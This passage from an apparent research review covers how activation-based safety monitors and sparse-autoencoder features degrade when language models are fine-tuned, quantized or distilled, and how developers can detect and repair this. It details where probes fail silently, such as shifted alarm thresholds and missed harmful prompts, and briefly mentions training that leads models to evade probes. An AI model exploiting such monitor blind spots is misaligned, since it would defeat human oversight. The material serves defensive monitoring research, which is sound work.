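Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, did measure reconstruction. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five generations, each time on text that the previous generation had written. A second series received the same amount of training on human text. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the original models and applied them unchanged to every generation.

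In Pythia, the old dictionary fitted the self-trained models worse with each generation, relative to the models trained on human text. In Gemma, the early layer stayed largely stable, the middle layer drifted moderately and the late layer drifted most. This is a harsh test, since repeated self-training also damages the model. By the fifth generation, the self-trained model's perplexity on human text was 2.13 times the comparison model's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma. But the reported gap excludes any loss of fit that training on human text also causes, so the total loss could be larger.

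Training the old autoencoder further on the new activations removed most of the gap in reconstruction in both models. But in Pythia, individual features remained less useful. Gupte and colleagues found that probes using only the one, two or five most informative features still did worse than in the comparison models. Probes using every feature did about as well, so the information was still there but spread over more features. In Gemma, retraining largely repaired this too, so the evidence for lasting damage to single features comes from one layer of a very small model.

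They explain how the fit can recover without the features recovering. Suppose one feature has strength *A* and another has strength *B*. An autoencoder could replace them with two features turned by 45 degrees, with strengths

(*A* + *B*) / √2 and (*A* − *B*) / √2

The new pair reconstructs the activation exactly as well as the original pair. A probe that reads both new features can recover *A* by adding them and dividing by √2, but a probe that reads only one can't separate *A* from *B*. This argument comes from a simplified autoencoder with no limit on the number of active features. Real autoencoders have such a limit, which discourages this mixing and may be why the effect isn't universal.

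After retraining a dictionary, a developer can't assume that a feature labelled "harmful request" still has that meaning, even if the dictionary reconstructs the model's activations very well. Testing the labelled features again on known examples would show which labels still hold.

### Measuring misalignment along old directions

A map made before training can also serve as a fixed reference for measuring how far training has moved a model. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used one to watch for emergent misalignment in four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

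Before fine-tuning, they found a direction for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote system prompts that told the model to show the trait or its opposite, and took the difference between the average activations. Every ten steps during fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts and averaged the activations to get *h*(now). For a trait direction *d* of length 1,

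drift = ( *h*(now) − *h*(start) ) · *d*

This gives seven numbers per checkpoint. The researchers trained a statistical model (a random forest) on fine-tuning runs from four datasets to estimate the share of misaligned answers from these numbers. They then tested it on three other datasets, counting a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

Of 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed four of them (1.8%) and raised five false alarms (2.0%), with an AUROC of 0.989. A version using seven random directions missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and one using seven directions for unrelated traits, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9%. The best version using a sparse autoencoder missed 31.8%.

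The monitor mostly detects misalignment as it appears and seldom predicts it. Across 24 runs that became dangerous, its first alarm came before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four runs, at the same checkpoint in sixteen and afterwards in four. But it takes much less compute than having a language model grade hundreds of answers at every checkpoint.

The monitor can also distinguish harmful training from safe training, not just detect that the model has changed. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on safe answers to the same questions. In Llama, the safe training caused 72% as much drift as the dangerous training, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. Across the four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of the safe ones.

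These old directions work partly because the method doesn't require them to keep their original meaning. Instead, the random forest learns from fine-tuned checkpoints which pattern of drift goes with misalignment. The method also judges a whole checkpoint from an average over many prompts, which is easier than judging a single request.

The calibration depends heavily on its examples. When calibrated without the datasets of harmful advice, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When the researchers also removed the last remaining dataset that had made all four models misaligned, it missed 68%. The main tests used LoRA. On full fine-tuning, the same monitor's AUROC was still at least 0.92, but with the old alarm threshold it missed about 21.5%. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned at the start, probably because it measures change from the starting point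 and much of the change had already happened.

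## Monitors left unchanged while the model is updated

Unlike the trait monitor of Nghiem and colleagues, a deployed probe classifies single requests. Its developer has usually set its weights and alarm threshold on an earlier version of the model. In 2026 several researchers tested unchanged probes on updated models.

### Twelve updates and four probes

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, for four tasks: detecting harmful requests, detecting high-stakes situations, detecting personal information, and separating unsafe requests from safe ones that use similar alarming words. The prompts for the last task come from a test set called XSTest. Duan calls the probe for this task a refusal-compliance probe, but its labels describe the prompts, not whether the model refused them.

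Five of the twelve updates were kinds of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to reduce the computing resources needed to run it. Three were LoRA fine-tunes, one each on general instructions, safety and removing personal information from text. Another three were the same fine-tunes with the added matrices merged into the original weights. The last was QLoRA, which trains a LoRA adapter on top of a quantized model, here on safety data. Three kinds of quantization were available only for Qwen. With six layers and five probes per combination, this gave 2,520 comparisons of a frozen probe before and after an update.

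| Update | Comparisons | Median change in AUROC | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the kind | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The gap between quantization and fine-tuning appeared in both models and is far too large to be due to chance. Duan's explanation is that developers design quantization to preserve what a model computes, whereas nothing in fine-tuning keeps the activations where they were when the probe was trained.

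The count of 2,520 overstates the evidence, though. It includes each LoRA fine-tune twice, before and after merging the adapter, which shouldn't change what the model computes. The five probes in each combination also learned from heavily overlapping examples. The comparison between LoRA and QLoRA is uneven because the QLoRA runs used only safety data, while the LoRA figure averages over three kinds of data, and harmfulness probes got worse mainly after safety training. The quantized base may therefore explain little of the extra ten points.

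### Which probes failed

The probes for personal information failed most often. Comparing probes by their fall in AUROC is slightly misleading, however, because AUROC changes little near 1. Suppose the scores of positive and negative cases follow normal distributions with the same spread. Then

AUROC = Φ(*d* / √2)

where *d* is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z*. If every probe lost 20% of its separation *d*, the AUROC of a probe starting at 0.848 would fall by 0.053, but that of a probe starting at 0.993 would fall by only 0.018. The last column of the next table uses this formula to convert Duan's medians into lost separation, so it is approximate.

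| Probe | Median AUROC before | Median change | Fell by 0.05 or more | Separation lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 31% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 12% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 12% |
| Look-alike requests | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 8% |

By this measure, the probes for personal information are more fragile, but much of the difference among the other three comes from their different starting points. Duan suggests that personal information is a fine detail of the text, which the model may encode along a minor direction that training easily displaces.

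It is less clear whether training on a subject damages the probe for that subject. Training on personal information degraded the personal-information probes most, and safety training left the look-alike probes fairly stable. But in a smaller test of three updates, including privacy and safety training, the personal-information probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 under all three. The harmfulness probes are better evidence that the subject of training matters, since they lost only 0.017 under privacy training and considerably more under safety training.

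New probes that Duan fitted to the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC across 42 comparisons, so most of the information had survived but the direction that carried it had moved. A component that kept its function while its output rotated would produce this result. Duan didn't trace which components changed, so the computation could also have moved to other components.

The main results may understate how much monitors of a model's answers degrade. In a small check of twelve comparisons, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes applied to the response and by 0.030 for probes applied to the prompt.

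### False alarms that AUROC doesn't show

A probe can also fail in use without any loss of AUROC. Shire and Kim trained each probe on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and chose the layer where it worked best. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with another public release and kept the same probe and threshold. They did this for 16 updates and tested two of them on a second dataset, for a total of 18 comparisons.

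AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the 18 probes had failed by Duan's criteria. But the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in another. The table shows some of these comparisons.

| Update | AUROC before / after | False-alarm rate relative to before | Harmful prompts detected before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 0.917 / 0.911 | 17.4× | 40% / 79% |
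| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 0.920 / 0.921 | 6.8× | 41% / 68% |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base models | 0.916 / 0.916 | 3.2× | 42% / 57% |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised | 0.973 / 0.976 | 5.9× | 71% / 90% |
| OLMo-2-7B, supervised to DPO | 0.986 / 0.986 | 1.05× | 83% / 84% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.978 / 0.973 | 0.055× | 74% / 37% |

In the first row, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio is above 15 because it averages the ratios from many random splits of the prompts.) A service that handles a million harmless requests a day would go from about 10,000 false alarms a day to about 150,000.

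This can happen without changing AUROC if the scores of harmless and harmful prompts rise by the same amount. If the harmless prompts' scores are normally distributed, a threshold that 1% of them exceed is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, and one that 15% exceed is 1.04 above it. A rise of about 1.3 standard deviations would therefore increase the rate from 1% to 15%. If both groups' scores have equal spreads, the same rise would increase detection from 40% to about 85%, not far from the 79% that Shire and Kim measured. The scores of both groups therefore seem to have risen together.

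In all ten comparisons where false alarms doubled, detection also rose, so those monitors had become too strict. The dangerous update was from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2, after which the monitor missed nearly two thirds of the harmful prompts, up from about a quarter. It raised hardly any false alarms, and its AUROC fell by only 0.004.

An update can raise the false-alarm rate even if the average score on harmless prompts stays the same. If the spread grows by a fifth, the old 1% threshold is only 1.94 new standard deviations above the average, and 2.6% of harmless prompts exceed it. Shire and Kim tested how well the average and spread account for changes in the false-alarm rate, using updates for which they had recorded their predictions in advance. Predictions based on both the new average and the new spread matched the change within a factor of 1.5 in 91% of 63 comparisons, against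 73% for predictions based on the shift in the average alone. Among the 22 comparisons where the rate had changed, the figures were 77% and 41%.

Loosening the threshold helped less than the raw counts suggest. The false-alarm rate doubled in ten comparisons with a 1% target and in five with a 5% target. But a shift of half a standard deviation raises a 1% false-alarm rate to 3.4%, a 3.4-fold increase, and a 5% rate to 12.6%, a 2.5-fold increase. The looser monitor has a smaller relative increase but adds about three times as many false alarms.

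Eight of the ten large rises came from the nine comparisons that start from a base model and feed both versions plain text. The other nine comparisons mostly update a chat model and use its chat template. Shire and Kim changed the kind of update and the input format together, so these counts don't show whether turning a base model into a chat model caused the large rises.

Duan found much larger falls in AUROC than Shire and Kim, who say they cannot explain the difference. Part of the reason may be that Duan tested every probe at six fixed layers, while Shire and Kim's main results use the layer where the probe worked best. At other layers, Shire and Kim saw AUROC fall by up to 0.106.

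### Safety training moves the threshold most

Shire and Kim compared kinds of training directly by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on either general instructions or safety conversations for the same number of steps. After 25 steps, the false-alarm rate was off its target by a typical factor of about 10 with safety data and 1.6 with general data, averaged across layers. After 100 steps, the factors were 4.6 and 1.4. A second safety dataset gave similar results, although it contained some of the test prompts. For all three datasets the error was largest at 25 steps, so training longer didn't make it worse. Each dataset had only one training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

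The direction in which activations move may explain why safety data harms the probe more than general data does. In one middle layer, 25 steps of safety training moved the average activation on harmless prompts by 51 units, where a unit is one standard deviation of a single entry. The cosine between this movement and the probe's direction was 0.041, so only 51 × 0.041 ≈ 2.1 units lay along that direction. General training moved the average by 29 units, but almost none of that lay along the probe's direction. Shire and Kim think safety training pushes harmless prompts slightly towards the side the probe classifies as harmful.

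This qualifies Duan's finding that safety training left the look-alike probes fairly stable. Those probes could still rank unsafe requests above safe ones, but their alarm rates might have changed. Duan recorded AUROC, calibration error and detection at fixed false-alarm rates, none of which gives the false-alarm rate at the old threshold.

### Realigning activations or re-setting the threshold

A developer can repair a stale probe without labelling new examples. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a matrix *A* that turns the new activations *h*′ back into the old ones:

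*A* · *h*′ ≈ *h*

The unchanged probe then reads *A* · *h*′ instead of *h*′. If an update rotated a head's output by 60 degrees, for example, *A* would rotate it back, and the probe's reading would return to its old value. The developer needs the old model, or at least its activations on the chosen prompts.

Duan tried this repair on 216 combinations, and it worked on all 111 that needed it. The standard was lenient, since recovering half of the lost AUROC counted as success. But the two most fragile types of probe recovered much more than half. Personal-information probes returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and harmfulness probes to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951. Matrices that Duan fitted to shuffled pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the repair depended on matching the two models.

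A realigned monitor can rank prompts well and still have its threshold in the wrong place. Shire and Kim tested realignment in 27 comparisons, nine of them on their own fine-tunes. They fitted the matrix either by ridge regression, which penalises large entries, or by Procrustes, which allows only rotations and reflections. The false-alarm rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 comparisons with ridge regression and in 13 with Procrustes. When the threshold is strict, even a small shift in scores matters. If the realigned scores of harmless prompts are 0.2 standard deviations too high, a 1% false-alarm rate becomes 1.7%. Their test is weak evidence of how well realignment restores AUROC, because AUROC had hardly fallen before realignment.

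Resetting the threshold is simpler. The developer runs stored harmless prompts through the new model and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceed. In the nine comparisons on plain text, this brought the average false-alarm rate on other prompts from the same source to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

Re-setting the threshold doesn't always restore detection to its old level. After the Mistral update in the first row of the table, the re-set monitor caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update. The 79% in the table came with fifteen times as many false alarms. In most of the other comparisons, detection stayed close to its earlier level or above it. The two repairs fix different faults, so a developer whose probe has lost AUROC could realign it first and then re-set the threshold on the realigned scores.

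The stored prompts also have to resemble the ones the monitor will be run on. *The base case*, an anonymous October 2026 submission that Shire and Kim describe, reports that resetting a threshold restores the false-alarm rate only when the harmless prompts come from the same population the developer used to validate the old threshold.

### Probes that work on a successor

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, obtained a more hopeful result with larger changes to the model. Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model distilled by DeepSeek. Distillation here means fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with a stronger model.

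Tsatsos also measured how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated. Each cell below gives this angle and the change in the probe's AUROC on XSTest.

| Base model | Distilled successor | Chat successor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° / −0.003 | 33.6° / −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° / −0.011 | 24.2° / +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° / +0.003 | 17.4° / +0.027 |
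| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° / +0.010 | 17.1° / +0.006 |

A simple calculation helps explain why such large angles led to only small losses. If rotation were the only problem, a probe 30 degrees from the best direction would keep cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation. If a new probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on a model, the old probe would still have 0.89. On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the angles predicted. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that the probes don't read. The successors were also slightly easier to probe than the base models, which made up for some of the loss.

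These results contradict Duan's less than they seem to. Tsatsos used prompts from XSTest, the source of Duan's most stable probes, and chose the best layer for each model. The probes' AUROC also had less room to fall on harder prompts. On OR-Bench prompts, the original probes' AUROC was only 0.67 to 0.84 before transfer, although it again changed little on the successor models.

Thresholds were the main weakness here too. At their default thresholds, probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are harmless when run on their own base models, and 38% to 68% when run on the distilled models. Even on the same model, a threshold set on one group of prompts worked poorly on another. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

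### Reading angles instead of raw activations

Another approach is to build a probe that depends less on the activations' exact directions. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each activation by its angles to a fixed set of 300 or 600 example texts, called anchors. If *g* is the activation on a new text and *a*ₖ the activation on anchor *k*, the probe receives one number per anchor:

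angle *k* = arccos( *g* · *a*ₖ / ( |*g*| |*a*ₖ| ) )

In their main version, *g* and *a*ₖ each join together the activations from every layer, so nobody has to pick a layer.

Suppose that activations have two entries, and that a text's activation has length 1 and points at 20 degrees, while two anchors point at 0 and 90 degrees. The text is then 20 degrees from one anchor and 70 degrees from the other. If an update rotates everything by 60 degrees, these angles stay the same, but the output of an ordinary probe that reads the first entry falls from cos 20° = 0.94 to cos 80° = 0.17. The method works only to the extent that the update moves the text and the anchors alike. Even then it can fail, because adding the same vector to every activation would change the angles.

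The method even lets a probe work on a different model. The developer runs the anchors through the new model once, without labels, and applies the old probe to the new angles. Bakker and Louizos moved safety probes between six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They chose the source model by its results on the other labelled models, and got an average AUROC of 0.864 on one dataset and 0.836 on another. Probes trained and tested on the same model with the same method got 0.949 and 0.875. Transfer was worse for predicting the right answers to questions about common misconceptions, where AUROC fell from 0.891 to 0.731. Transfer sometimes failed even when a new probe could easily detect the property in the new model.

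Shire and Kim found that the anchored probes held up better than ordinary ones after updates to a single model. The ordinary probes lost 5 to 10 points of AUROC, averaged over layers, after LoRA training on a few hundred refusal examples. This test also used XSTest, so XSTest probes aren't always as stable as they were for Duan and Tsatsos. The threshold still needs to be checked when using anchored probes.

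### Which stage of training does most damage

*Fighting the drift*, an anonymous October 2026 submission that Shire and Kim summarise, tracked frozen probes through the supervised, preference and reinforcement-learning stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the gap between the frozen probes and newly fitted ones appeared after the supervised stage. Label-free realignment closed much of this gap, but sometimes left a probe worse than a newly fitted one, or even worse than it was before realignment. These failures qualify Duan's finding that all 111 repairs succeeded.

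Shire and Kim's own figures show the same order. In OLMo-2, the supervised stage multiplied the false-alarm rate by 5.9, while the two later stages left it within 6% of its previous value. However, they also switched from plain text to the chat template at the supervised stage.

Evidence from newly fitted probes also points to the supervised stage. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that the accuracy of probes reading what OLMo-2-7B was keeping track of in its prompt rose from 79% to 95% at the supervised stage and then levelled off. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that probes for truth make fewer errors on every post-trained version of OLMo-3 than on its base model. A developer who keeps the base model's probe may therefore miss the accuracy that a new probe would gain, as well as lose some of the old probe's accuracy.

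*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning on new tasks changed models' safety and factual accuracy more than reinforcement learning with checkable answers did. But the supervised stage usually comes first, when there is the most to change, so its large effect on probes may not be due to the training method itself. Tsatsos left models trained only by reinforcement learning out of the main test because their activations had barely changed (their cosine similarity to the base model's was at least 0.9998).

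Training on rewards may still put a probe out of date. In *The Probe Went Silent*, a discussion of the paper *Obfuscation Atlas*, the pseudonymous blogger bigsnarfdude writes that ordinary task training can change the concept a probe tracks, even when nothing in the training pushes the model to evade the probe. By this account, a reward that makes a shortcut look like a reasonable strategy is enough. The account is second-hand, but it is a reason to check probes after reinforcement learning too.

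### Checks after an update

Any change to the weights is a reason to test the monitor again, however short the training, since 25 steps were enough to do serious damage. Quantization is probably a smaller risk, but a quick check is still worth running after it. Duan's reassuring figures are for AUROC, which doesn't measure performance at a fixed threshold, and Shire and Kim cite a study of pruning, another form of compression, in which a probe's alarm rate at a fixed threshold fell.

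The test that takes the least effort is to run stored harmless prompts through the updated model and count the alarms at the old threshold. Shire and Kim compared this test with other checks in 156 combinations of update and layer. They called a monitor damaged if its false-alarm rate on separate prompts had at least doubled or fallen by at least half.

| Check | Damaged monitors flagged | Undamaged monitors cleared |
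|---|---|---|
| Duan's AUROC criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Counting alarms on stored harmless prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Estimating the rate from the average and spread of their scores | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Testing for any change in the distribution of their scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The counting method is less reliable with small samples. On 1,000 fresh prompts, a monitor whose true rate is still 1% should raise about 10 alarms, but could easily raise from 4 to 17 by chance. On 5,000 prompts, it should raise about 50, usually between about 36 and 64, so a doubling is much easier to see. The stored prompts should include harmless ones that sound alarming. After the Mistral update with the largest rise, the monitor at one layer flagged 48% of such prompts, up from 5%.

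If only the scores on harmful prompts have fallen, harmless prompts cannot reveal the loss of detection, however many the developer tests. The developer needs to run labelled harmful prompts and count how many still score above the threshold. This test can miss failures on any kind of harm that the labelled set leaves out. An average can also hide a failure on one kind, so it makes sense to count each kind separately.

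The developer can then use AUROC on the same labelled prompts to help choose a repair. If AUROC has held steady, resetting the threshold may be enough. If it has fallen, the developer can try realignment, or fit a new probe and see how much better it does. If the new probe also does badly, the information is gone, has moved to another layer, or is no longer in a form that a linear probe can read.

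Comparing activations is a poor substitute for any of these tests. The false-alarm rate tripled between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, even though a standard measure of similarity between the two models' activations stayed above 0.99 at every layer. Conversely, Tsatsos found that probes still ranked prompts well despite large rotations.

A developer with many probes may not have time to test them all at once. Duan trained a predictor to rank probes by how likely they were to fail, using only information available before testing the updated model. Rechecking 30% of the probes with this ranking could find up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than using a simple table of past averages. But the predictor was hardly better than the table on a language model absent from its training data, and it only indicates which probes to test first.

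All these tests should use the deployed system's prompt format. Tsatsos ran chat models on plain text, and three of Shire and Kim's updates changed both the weights and the text around the user's message. A probe that passes on plain text could fail once the service adds its chat template and system prompt.

The model's behaviour also needs to be tested separately. The compression study that Shire and Kim cite found that a harmfulness probe can keep its AUROC even when the model stops refusing. In one reinforcement learning run in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, the model's accuracy fell from 59% to 51%, but a newly fitted probe decoded the relevant information about as well as before.
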